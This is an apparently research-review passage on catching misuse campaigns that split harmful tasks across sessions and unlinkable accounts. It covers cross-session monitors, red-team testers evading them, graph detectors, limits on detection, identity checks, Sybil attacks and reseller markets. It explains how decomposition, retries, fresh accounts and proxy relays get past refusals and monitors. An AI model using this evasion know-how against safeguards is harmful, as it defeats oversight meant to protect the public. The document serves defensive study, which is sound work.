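Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also had six people try to defeat successive versions of the monitor over two months. The testers could see its scores and clusters, which a real attacker could not. They made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user identities.

The monitor had two main weaknesses. It sometimes scattered one campaign's activity among neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and it kept ambiguous examples in memory for too long, which caused false alarms. The final version checks several related clusters instead of one and ranks the stored examples so that the second model receives the strongest evidence.

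The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers planted false information to mislead the second model. It caught all 29 sessions in which testers divided a task within one conversation. These rates come from an exercise meant to improve the monitor, so they are weaker evidence than a test of a finished version against new attackers would be.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though it wasn't designed to. People who develop a jailbreak usually try many variations, often from different accounts, and the monitor grouped these together. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but within a single conversation the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand words.

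That is an advantage for the defender, but it depends on repetition. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that someone who works very hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

### Linking actions in a graph

Monitors can also connect sessions by linking the agent's actions, much as fraud teams link cards and devices. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this built from 24 campaigns described in public reports, including the 2025 espionage campaign and ScopeCreep. The reports directly documented the attackers' use of a language model in 13 campaigns, and in six it was unconfirmed.

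The researchers divided each campaign into pieces and reworded them until a judge that read one prompt at a time accepted them. This process is why the judge performed near chance on the final set. An agent then carried out the pieces in an isolated environment with imitation targets.

The detector draws a graph in which each point is one of the agent's actions or its result. Lines connect consecutive actions, actions in the same session, and actions that involve the same file or internet address. A link through a very common file counts for less. Seven classifiers used information from this graph to label each point as harmful or harmless, and their overall F1 scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. F1 combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R:

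F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The results for individual campaigns were much more uneven. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.81 on the espionage campaign and 0.06 on a campaign with only 16 pieces in the original data. Its accuracy was about 95% on both. Nearly all the test data for the small campaign was harmless, so 95% accuracy means the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless points. An F1 of 0.06 implies about 97% of its alarms were false. Mehta and colleagues correctly attribute the low scores to the small number of harmful examples, but harmful examples would be even rarer on a real service.

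Their method for combining the labels could make this worse, because it scores a chain of linked actions by its most suspicious point. If 5% of harmless points set off an alarm and these mistakes were independent, a harmless chain of 20 points would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The harmless data is a bigger concern because Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented those records, whereas the harmful ones came from an agent that really ran the tasks. The researchers matched the two sets on features such as length and file size, but left a full check for remaining differences to later work. A classifier could therefore have scored well partly by distinguishing real records from invented ones.

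It is also unclear how much the links between sessions contributed, because the detector received a record of the agent's actions while the judge received only the prompt. Three of the four kinds of link summarised for the classifiers connect actions within one session. A fairer comparison would give a detector the same records without the links between sessions.

*Magnet* (2026) suggests tracking the capabilities that a user accumulates over several sessions, before they have combined into anything harmful. In principle, this should work better on matched benign requests than a buffer of suspicious requests does, because an answer can add to what someone is able to do even if the request looked innocent. But many honest users acquire the same capabilities, so a provider would still need some way to tell them from users who intend harm.

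### Why the scores can't be ranked together

The graph detector's score of 0.96 doesn't mean it is better than the monitor that caught 65.8% of campaigns, because the tests count different things and use different harmless cases for comparison.

| Test | What it counts | One reported result | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Users | AUC of 0.86 | Users who send pieces of WMDP questions |
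| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | Campaigns with at least one refusal | 65.8% caught, 1.47% false positives | Recorded agent and web conversations |
| Mehta and colleagues | An agent's actions and their results | F1 of 0.96 | Records invented by a language model |
| Azarafrooz | Histories of many sessions | 19 of 26 caught | 28 histories, half of them deliberately confusing |
| Pramod and colleagues | Conversations | 95.6% caught, up to 10% false positives | Harmless tasks in several steps |

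F1 is especially misleading because it depends on how common misuse is in the test. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.95 if half the cases are harmful, but about 0.04 if one in a thousand is. AUC doesn't depend on how common misuse is, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that a provider couldn't use because they would flag far too many people.

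A monitor can also score well on a benchmark by using a feature unrelated to misuse. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that in an older benchmark called CoSafe, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless conversation has one. A program that only counted messages would get a perfect AUC of 1. The paper's own benchmark avoids this by giving every conversation eight user messages. Mehta and colleagues had the same problem when their first harmless examples each had only one session, which made them almost trivial to separate from the attacks.

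Comparisons within one test are more reliable because the monitors face the same cases, but they are fair only if each monitor is allowed the same number of false alarms. When there are 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the ordinary monitor can match the new monitor's 85% recall only by interrupting 90,100 harmless conversations per million instead of 43,000.

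## What is the limit when accounts cannot be linked?

When a provider can't tell which accounts belong together, it can stop a well-divided task only by also refusing honest people who want the same help. The August 2026 paper *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* calculates that, in its main example, stopping every attack means refusing about one in six matched benign requests, even if the monitor identifies exactly what each request is for. If the provider refuses only 1% of these benign requests, most attacks succeed.

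Some clustering monitors still do well in tests where accounts cannot be linked, mainly because those tests include few harmless users who ask for the same things as the attacker.

### The two-worlds argument

Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of help, and each is requested through a different account. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers on a home computer, or the accounts might belong to three strangers with ordinary uses for the answers. If the requests, their timing and the account details are the same in both cases, a monitor that relies only on this record must treat the requests the same way, even though only the first case involves an attack.

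A more capable monitor has the same problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proves that the argument also applies to anything the provider computes from the record, including embeddings, classifier scores and draft answers. A better classifier can work out what a request would provide, but not who will end up with the answer. Only evidence from outside the record, such as a verified identity, could distinguish the two worlds.

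The argument doesn't show that three strangers are as likely an explanation as one person using three accounts. If people rarely ask for any of the pieces, three strangers would be unlikely to request all three in the same week, and the provider could reasonably suspect a single person.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of catching a campaign when accounts cannot be linked. Let π be the probability that, in a given week, a group of honest users behaves exactly as a campaign would. A monitor that raises false alarms in at most a share α of harmless weeks can catch the campaign with probability at most α/π. If such a group appears one week in ten and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of harmless weeks, the monitor can catch at most 10% of campaigns. If the group appears less than one week in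 a hundred, at the same false alarm rate, the bound exceeds 1 and sets no limit.

### The price of stopping an attack

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* measures attack success, the share of harmful tasks for which the attacker gets every necessary piece, and denial, the share of matched benign requests that the monitor blocks.

The simplest case allows one attempt at each piece and assumes that nothing distinguishes the attacker's request for a piece from the honest ones. The monitor has the full history and knows which piece each request supplies, so no real monitor could do better. The lowest attack success it can guarantee across all the tasks is

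attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

Here B is the average number of matched benign requests the provider is willing to block during a campaign, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task.

A task fails if any one piece is missing, so the provider should choose the piece with the fewest matches. It then has to block every request that matches that piece, because any of them could be the attacker's. If a task's three pieces have 40, 12 and 25 matches, the task adds 12 to D. A provider that can block only a quarter of D requests on average does best by making one random choice for the whole campaign. With probability one in four it blocks the chosen piece of every task, and with probability three in four it blocks nothing and the attacker succeeds.

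The researchers applied the formula to 91 tasks that together need 365 pieces, an average of about four each. If each piece had one benign match, stopping every task would mean blocking one piece per task, and so 91 of the 365 matches, or about 25%.

They also collected 11,393 actual matches, between 10 and 53 for each piece. With these, D is 1,998, or 17.5% of the matches. A provider that accepted 1% denial could block about 114 matches, and the attacker would still succeed 94% of the time.

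### When honest users are recognisable

A monitor can stop misuse while blocking far fewer honest requests if those requests come from accounts the provider already knows. Suppose one company's account asks for the same piece every week, while the attacker's requests come from new accounts. The monitor can choose one piece of each task, block the first request for it from any unfamiliar account, and allow the company's later requests.

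When all the matches for a piece came from one lasting group, this rule stopped every task by denying about 0.8% of matches (91 of the 11,393), or one per task. When every match came from a new group, the denial rate was the full 17.5%. The rule can deny so few matches only because most honest users are familiar, and it treats every honest newcomer as a possible attacker.

Real services presumably fall between these extremes, but no public data show where. The researchers tried 800 random ways of grouping the matches. At 1% denial, the median attack success was 80%, and nine-tenths of the results were between 36% and 91%.

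### What repeated attempts change

If a blocked user can try again, up to R attempts in all, the formula becomes

attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β]))

Here β is the share of benign requests, including repeated ones, that the monitor blocks. d corresponds to D, but it is a share of honest users' needs, with each need counted once no matter how many times the person tries.

In the median grouping, d is 0.0506. At 1% denial and one attempt, attack success is 1 − 0.01/0.0506, or about 80%. Sixteen attempts raise the bracketed term to 15.85 and attack success to about 99%. Even when honest users came from lasting groups, attack success at 1% denial rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

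The attacker succeeds more often because honest users also retry. To keep a piece from the attacker, the monitor has to block all sixteen attempts, and it must also block every attempt by honest people who want that piece. The same budget of blocked requests is therefore enough to block only about a sixteenth as many people.

This increase depends on how the provider counts denial. If it counts people who never get an answer, instead of blocked requests, attack success no longer depends on the number of attempts. Shutting out 1% of honest users then leaves attack success at 80%. Counting people is arguably a better measure of the harm to customers, though 80% is still a poor result for the defender.

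It also requires a monitor that recognises every new attempt as a request for the same piece. The real monitors in the experiments couldn't do this reliably. In an easier test with a fixed attack, two of them stayed within the limits on denial and cut average attack success to 8.75% and 0%. One more attempt per piece raised both figures to almost 99%.

The provider can't easily learn from its refusals either, because a refusal doesn't reveal whether the person was an attacker or an honest user.

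### Ten policies on 91 tasks

The researchers built their tests from 491 synthetic programming tasks related to hacking, all of which two commercial models refused. For 262 of these, a local model failed to complete the task alone but succeeded after a provider's model had answered each piece separately. The researchers kept the 91 of those 262 tasks for which every piece had at least ten benign matches.

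Language models produced the matches by rewriting each piece for an innocent setting. A match counted only if its answer passed the same software test as the answer to the attacker's request, so each match asked for help that would do the same job.

The ten policies were supposed to block at most 1% of these matches and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The table shows the results with one attempt per piece. The researchers set the thresholds on separate tasks, so some policies went over the limits in the test. The researchers did not use the new kinds of task to train the policies or set their thresholds.

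| Policy | Attack success, familiar kinds of task | Matches blocked | Attack success, new kinds of task | Matches blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier, current request only | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| General harm classifier, current request only | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
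| Judge with earlier requests and a list of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Comparison with known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Three policies using clustering, retrieval or a record of capabilities | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of every piece, counted across the service | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy that stayed within both limits let at least 97.6% of attacks succeed. On the new kinds of task, when matches were plentiful, a second attempt raised this to 100%.

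The policy in the last row had exact information about which piece each request supplied, and it blocked any request that would complete a task, as if the whole service were one user. It stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matches. When it kept a separate count for each account and the attacker used new accounts, it blocked no matches and stopped no attacks. A monitor that could also identify which answers reached the same person would stop every attack without blocking any matches. These three monitors differ only in whether they count pieces across the whole service, by account or by person, which is strong evidence that the provider is missing a way to link accounts rather than a better classifier.

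The results for the language-model judges are weaker evidence. The judges were all the same small model, with 2 billion parameters, and read only the first 400 characters of each request. Every match opened with background text so long that the judges almost never reached the actual request. When the researchers removed that text and rescored the requests, none of the policies' scores separated the attackers' requests from the matches much better than chance. This supports the theory but doesn't show how well a strong judge would do.

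### How realistic the assumptions are

The choice of tasks favours the attacker. D depends on the rarest piece of each task, and the researchers kept only tasks in which the rarest piece had ten matches. A real task may need a piece that few honest people request, such as the steps closest to a weapon's use in the biology experiment by Russinovich and colleagues. Blocking that piece would affect few honest users.

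When the researchers reduced the matches to one per attacker request, the judge with a running summary held attack success on new kinds of task to 40%, apparently within both limits. It rose to 84% with five attempts per piece.

The matches are also artificial. They show that the same help has innocent uses, but not how often real customers ask for it, which greatly affects the share of harmless requests a defence appears to block. In one of the paper's simulated mixes, matches made up 0.061% of all harmless requests. The policy with exact knowledge would then block only about 155 harmless requests per million, which most providers would probably consider excellent. But nearly all of those requests would come from security engineers and others with good reasons to ask, and a quarter of their requests for this kind of help would be refused.

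The assumption that accounts are free and unlinkable is realistic for some attackers but overstates what others can do. Proxy networks replace the accounts that Anthropic bans, though Anthropic has linked thousands of their accounts. An attacker without a network's resources may have trouble getting even a few accounts that look unrelated.

Accounts may also resemble each other in how their owners work. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tried to link attempts to hijack a company's AI agents, using the order of the agents' actions and small habits of wording. On a synthetic benchmark, their method rated a pair of sessions from the same campaign above an unrelated pair 82% of the time. They did not test the method against attackers who could see the scores and adjust to them.

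This could help an investigator rank leads, but it is too weak to link accounts by itself. A thousand sessions form about 500,000 pairs, so a method that wrongly linked 1% of them would produce about 5,000 false links.

Finally, the model lets the attacker wait as long as necessary between requests without penalty, while a real attacker may have a deadline or need one answer before asking the next question. Delay can also help the provider. Khilar points out that if a campaign differs even slightly from honest use, the evidence adds up over the weeks, as it does in a cumulative sum. Closer imitation of honest users slows detection, but only perfect imitation prevents it. This accumulation of evidence is more useful against distillation, which goes on for weeks, than against the tasks in these experiments, which need between two and six pieces of help.

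### Why clustering still works in some tests

Three other studies report that a monitor can catch campaigns across accounts it can't link. Their results are compatible with the two-worlds argument, because the studies gave the monitor more information or tested it on honest users who were easier to tell from attackers.

| Study | What the monitor sees | Who counts as benign | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
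| *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* | Requests and account groupings | People who want the same pieces, plus ordinary users | At least 97.6% attack success within both limits |
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | Agents' conversations, including their actions | Recorded software work and web browsing | 65.8% of campaigns caught, 1.47% of harmless conversations interrupted |
| *TwinGate* | Text of requests, without accounts | Requests from general instruction datasets | Over 76% of harmful aims caught, under 0.2% of harmless requests blocked |
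| Khilar | A week of requests from each account | Real chatbot users | Distillation caught in 86% to 100% of weeks, false alarms in about 2% |

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues gave their monitor evidence that a list of requests may not contain. In their published example campaigns, all the agents work on the same file, which three unrelated customers would be unlikely to do. Their harmless traffic also included few benign requests matched to the harmful ones. The clustering policy in the ten-policy comparison received only requests and used a much smaller judge, so its failure is weak evidence against the original monitor.

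Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assumed even less information than the two-worlds argument allows. (Bowen Sun is the lead author of both papers.) They trained a model to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even when their wording has little in common. The system blocks a request that lands close enough to an earlier one. A second model prevents some false alarms by giving near-copies of earlier requests the same verdict as before.

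TwinGate did well on harmful aims that were not in its training data. But a harmful aim counted as caught if the system blocked any one of its pieces, and the researchers had removed harmless requests that a safety classifier flagged. That probably excluded many honest users whose requests resemble an attacker's, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. The harmless data did include tasks split up by the same models, so the system wasn't just recognising how those models split tasks. More likely, it learned which subjects are common in harmful tasks and rare in ordinary ones. This is useful for screening, but it would also make an honest specialist in one of those subjects look suspicious.

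In the ten-policy comparison, TwinGate blocked nothing at settings that met both limits. Settings that met only the limit on matches blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary requests. The comparison at first cut each request to its first 64 tokens (word fragments), about 4% of the typical length. Correcting this helped TwinGate recognise the pieces but not distinguish the attacker's requests from the matches.

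Khilar tested the monitor on about a million messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, plus 50 simulated accounts that sent maths problems from a dataset made for training models. The monitor looks for groups of accounts whose requests move towards the same subjects in a given week. The detection rates in the table come from 17 weeks that Khilar set aside until the design was final. In earlier tests, monitors that checked accounts one by one caught almost nothing.

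Honest users also cluster around shared subjects, so Khilar concludes that a monitor can pick out a campaign only if the campaign looks more unusual than every honest group that week. Because the monitor detects shared subjects rather than harmful intent, an honest team running a standard maths test from ten accounts set it off about as often as distillation did. The monitor missed campaigns made up of real users' requests. Khilar expects that a relay like Moonshot's could be invisible to any monitor that sees only requests, though the study didn't simulate such a relay.

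The simulated campaigns were also unusually large relative to the traffic. Their 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts under comparison. When that share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms under control. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 accounts would be 0.05%.

Khilar also ran what may be the only published test of baseline creep on language-model traffic. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks that the monitor used to set its thresholds, the most robust version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%.

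Evading detection makes distillation less effective. In Khilar's tests, a small model trained on data from campaigns that evaded every detector improved at most 42% as much as it did with data from the easily detected campaign. That result comes from one very small model and one maths benchmark, and it may not apply to someone who needs only a few answers.

None of these studies took a monitor that reads full agent conversations and tested it on honest users who want the same help as the attacker. Such a test would show how much the clustering monitors' success depends on the choice of harmless traffic.

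## How can a service tie accounts to people or make new ones costly?

A service can tie accounts together by checking payment details, devices and identity documents, and most of these checks also make each extra account more expensive to open. The checks deter people with little money and campaigns that need thousands of accounts. They are much less effective against a well-funded group that needs only a few accounts, or against resellers, who let many people use one account that has passed every check.

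### One person with many identities

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied the problem in peer-to-peer systems, where strangers' computers store files for one another with no company in charge. Such a system might copy a file to several computers so that no single owner can destroy it, but the copies give no protection if one person owns all the computers.

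A service can make every newcomer use up some limited resource, for example by solving a computational puzzle. Douceur proves that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants, so someone with 100 ordinary computers can present 100 identities. The attacker is held to that number only if the system tests everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers one at a time, a single computer can solve one puzzle after another and collect identities without limit.

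Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem, because if two vouchers are enough, an attacker with two accepted identities can admit any number of others. Douceur concludes that, under realistic conditions, only a trusted authority can prevent Sybil attacks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must make sure nobody gets two identities, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

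An AI provider is better placed than a peer-to-peer system because it decides who gets an account. But it can't tell on its own whether two customers are the same person, so it relies on banks, phone companies and governments that have already dealt with them. Douceur warns that a system that relies on an outside authority can become insecure when that authority changes something for unrelated reasons. For instance, phone checks would get weaker if phone numbers became much cheaper.

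### What each kind of evidence adds

| Evidence | What it adds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Accounts that share a card probably have the same payer | Colleagues and families share cards, and thieves use other people's |
| Phone number | Each extra account needs another number | Numbers are cheap to buy in bulk |
| Device and network signals | One machine or address may be behind several accounts | Offices share addresses, and a relay hides its customers' |
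| Identity document and selfie | Each extra account needs another person or a good forgery | The person who passes the check may not be the one who uses the account |
| Vetting of an organisation | A registered body answers for the account and its purpose | It says little about what each employee does |
| Account age | A new identity takes time to become useful | Old accounts can be sold or stolen |

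Several of these signals both link accounts and raise the cost of creating them. If an operator pays for twenty accounts with one card, the provider can link them, and to avoid this the operator has to find nineteen more cards. A check that never catches anyone may therefore still help the provider by making the campaign more expensive.

Unlike a flat sign-up fee, an identity check can make further accounts harder to open than the first. An honest customer already has a passport and a face, so the first account takes only a few minutes, while each further one requires somebody else's. This works only if the provider keeps a record of which documents people have already used. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations on its developer platform, each document could verify one organisation every 90 days. One person could therefore verify about four organisations a year, much like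 solving Douceur's puzzles one after another, but more slowly.

### Identity checks and vetted access in 2026

Anthropic asks only some customers for identification. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it may do so when a user tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user must photograph a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies a business also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

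Providers check users more thoroughly before relaxing safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals fewer refusals. Since October 2026 it has had three levels. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work. The middle level is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owners' permission, and each can have up to 75 users. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation must show a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of a recent job. The highest level covers tests of systems such as power grids and allows 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application for this level with the US government.

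These conditions make a false identity slow to build, but some of them show skill rather than good intentions. For example, a larger firm can qualify with recent public credit for finding a software flaw. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed that two of the companies they had broken into had paid them legitimate rewards for reporting flaws.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue level open to individuals and a Red level for organisations. Individuals must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer screening, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also register a physical security key, which makes the account harder to steal. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to have a research purpose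 that fits its mission and controls against misuse by its own staff, and to report any suspected misuse of its access within 24 hours. Research that fits an organisation's mission is authorised but not necessarily safe. The virus research planned for a military institute, which Anthropic investigated in May, might have met the mission requirement.

Vetting could also reduce the harm to honest people who want the same help as an attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* showed that a monitor can block far fewer benign requests matched to an attacker's when most of those benign requests come from groups it recognises. If most professional security testers joined a vetted programme, a provider could be stricter with unfamiliar accounts and interrupt fewer professionals. Newcomers to the field would still face the stricter treatment.

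### Identifying another company's users

An app's developer attaches a code, called a safety identifier, to a user's requests to OpenAI. When OpenAI is confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks that identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock it. The user could return to the app under a new account, so OpenAI tells developers to prevent this.

That makes the developer responsible for identifying users too. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends generally requiring users to log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. If an app lets people try it without logging in, the developer can send a session identifier instead, but a visitor who starts a new session then looks like a new person.

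Developers are supposed to scramble the username or email address with a hash function, so that the provider gets a stable code but not a name. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes these codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which saves developers from setting up each connection separately. The method depends on the developer's honesty, and a reseller that wants to hide its customers has no reason to supply accurate identifiers.

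### When the account holder is not the user

Proxy networks, which supplied the accounts for many of the distillation campaigns, are part of a larger market. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which some people obtain accounts, others get them through identity checks, and others relay customers' requests or find the customers. Few participants do more than one or two of these jobs. When a provider bans one relay's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

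Identity checks fail here even when the documents are genuine. According to Qian, agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete verification in person, so the provider has the real name and face of someone who never sends a request. Sellers can later use that person's face to open fraudulent financial accounts and leave them with the legal trouble. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that Qian's report rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and that nobody has independently verified some of its claims.

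The best measurements of this market come from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. The researchers began with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 whose published code used a language model through an API, official or not, including 21 that used a shadow API. By following the addresses in that code to other projects, they identified 17 shadow APIs, used in 187 papers. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17, only one had a valid corporate registration, and four have since closed.

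These figures fit Uren's account of ordinary people buying access from resellers. Zhang and colleagues did not try to measure how many accounts the resellers control or how much misuse passes through them.

They also tested whether three of the services supplied the models they advertised. Of 24 model connections, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers, and another three gave answers substantially different from the official model's. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The identification test is probabilistic, but its results suggest that resellers send some requests to cheaper models. If so, a provider that could tell a reseller's customers apart might still receive only some of the requests in one customer's campaign.

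Stolen keys create a different mismatch, because the account holder is a real customer who has done nothing wrong. In one case from Anthropic's September report, an intruder used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key is more useful to a thief if its account has passed stricter vetting. At the lowest level of its cyber programme, Anthropic currently requires keys to expire within seven days and plans to stop allowing keys from December 15, 2026. A seven-day limit would have cut the intruder's three weeks to one at most, unless the intruder could keep stealing new keys.

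### How a price per identity changes the budget

An operator who needs N accounts at a price of c each pays N × c. In the earlier example, a campaign that produces twenty flags in a day needs five accounts to stay below a threshold of five flags. Alibaba's distillation campaign used almost 25,000 accounts. The table shows what each campaign's accounts would cost at three invented prices. The middle price is close to the only one Qian gives for a borrowed identity, which is under $30 for an iris scan sold to pass a different company's check.

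| Price per account | Campaign with 5 accounts | Campaign with 25,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $5 | $25,000 |
| $30 | $150 | $750,000 |
| $300 | $1,500 | $7.5 million |

A hobbyist with $500 could afford the small campaign at $30 per account but not at $300. A state agency with $5 million would spend 0.03% of its budget on the same campaign at $300 per account. To make the campaign unaffordable for the agency, the provider would have to make each account cost more than $1 million, which no honest customer would pay. Douceur's result about unequal computing resources also applies to unequal budgets.

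Account prices matter more to campaigns that need many accounts. At $300 per account, the distillation campaign would cost more than the agency's whole budget. Bans raise the cost further because the operator has to buy replacements. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, replacing them at $30 each would have cost about $150,000.

A stricter monitor also increases the operator's cost. If the provider lowered the threshold from five flags to three, each account could safely produce only two, so the small campaign would need ten accounts instead of five. But if the requests never produce flags, the operator needs extra accounts only to keep the pieces of the task apart, and can reuse them for the next task.

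The real price of a verified account is unknown. Qian reports that resellers sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, which would be difficult if accounts were expensive to replace. But some resellers may cover their costs by selling customers' conversations, and some pay with stolen cards.

### What the checks cost honest users

Some people have good reasons not to give a chatbot company their name, and someone who asks about an illness or an abusive partner may stop asking if they have to identify themselves. The usual response is to check only accounts that show signs of risk, as Anthropic does. This protects most users' privacy, but a campaign made of harmless-looking requests may never trigger a check. Qian, who acknowledges using Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore, was not asked for identification.

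Some people can't pass the checks. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, temporary paper IDs or student cards, so people without a standard document have no obvious alternative. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and it requires individuals to have a paid plan as well as a security key. Errors can also shut out people who qualify. OpenAI apologised for a technical error that removed access from some individual Daybreak users, who then had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a failed verification.

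Stored documents are another risk. Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic can view them but says it does not copy them to its own systems. This keeps the images separate from Anthropic's records of conversations, but it puts many people's documents in one place. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy also lists facial geometry templates among the data Anthropic may collect. If these leaked, customers could not change their faces as they would a password.

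For small developers, the burden is mostly extra work. A two-person company may have to build a log-in system, keep blocked users out and answer for its users' behaviour, while a large company already has staff for this. A new security firm can't meet the one-year registration rule, though it may qualify another way.

Limits on new accounts avoid most of these problems because they don't require a name. A provider could allow each new account only a few requests a day and raise the limit over several months. An operator would then have to prepare accounts long in advance, and would lose that time whenever the provider banned them. But honest newcomers would have to wait too. Anthropic attributed only about six requests a day per account to Moonshot's relay, so if those accounts carried no other requests, a limit of twenty a day would not have slowed it.

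### Proving uniqueness without a name

Personhood credentials are a proposed way to limit each person to one account without telling the service who they are. A trusted issuer, such as a government, first checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. The applicant's phone then creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without learning what it is.

When someone opens an account, their phone combines the secret with the service's name to produce a pseudonym. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof that the pseudonym comes from a certified secret, without revealing which one. A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given service, so the service would easily spot a second account or a return after a ban. Pseudonyms differ between services, and companies can't match them.

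This would answer much of the objection about anonymity, and the AI company would hold no passport images that could leak. The issuer would still have to examine documents or bodies, so the risks of exclusion and data breaches would move to the issuer. A person with credentials from several issuers could open several accounts. Wrongful bans would also become more serious, because an innocent person could not open a new account.

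Credentials don't stop people from selling or lending their identities either. The iris scans in Qian's example came from a black market around Worldcoin, which uses them to verify that each participant is a unique person. A credential guarantees that twenty accounts belong to twenty people, but one operator may have paid all of them. Because pseudonyms differ between services, they also would not help providers recognise a campaign that uses several companies' models.

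### Legal duties to identify customers

Anthropic says its identity checks help it comply with legal obligations, but does not say which obligations. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. That proposal concerned rented computing power, which is different from access to a finished model.

A government can also make identification necessary without requiring it directly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Access returned on July 1. Checking only suspicious accounts would not have satisfied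 the order, because Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality.

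## Can activity be pooled without exposing everyone's conversations?

A provider can study patterns across millions of conversations without letting its analysts read them, and Anthropic and Google both do. But protections that hide individuals also hide small campaigns, so Anthropic switches some of these protections off when it looks for misuse. Companies share much less with each other. They exchange tips and some information about distillation, but no public system combines activity across several AI providers.

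### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find out how people use Claude without having to decide beforehand what to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it processes a sample of conversations:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. The answers are called facets. The model has instructions to leave out private details.
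2. The system turns one facet, such as the topic, into an embedding and groups similar conversations into clusters.
3. It discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads some of the facets in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation.

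Analysts see only the clusters that remain after all five steps. The third step counts accounts as well as conversations because one busy user could otherwise fill a cluster.

To test Clio's privacy protections, the researchers had a model grade material from 5,000 conversations at several stages. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries from the first step and none of the final cluster summaries. The grader was right on 98% of a separate set of test examples, so these results are encouraging but don't guarantee privacy. Clio also assigned 94% of about 19,500 invented conversations to the right broad topic, and a run on 100,000 conversations cost roughly $49.

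Later tests of Clio's privacy reached different results. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats and found that an outsider who already knew a few facts about someone could recover that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from clusters prepared for outside researchers, and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not rule out their attack, and that only a mathematical guarantee would be enough.

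### Clio without its privacy limits

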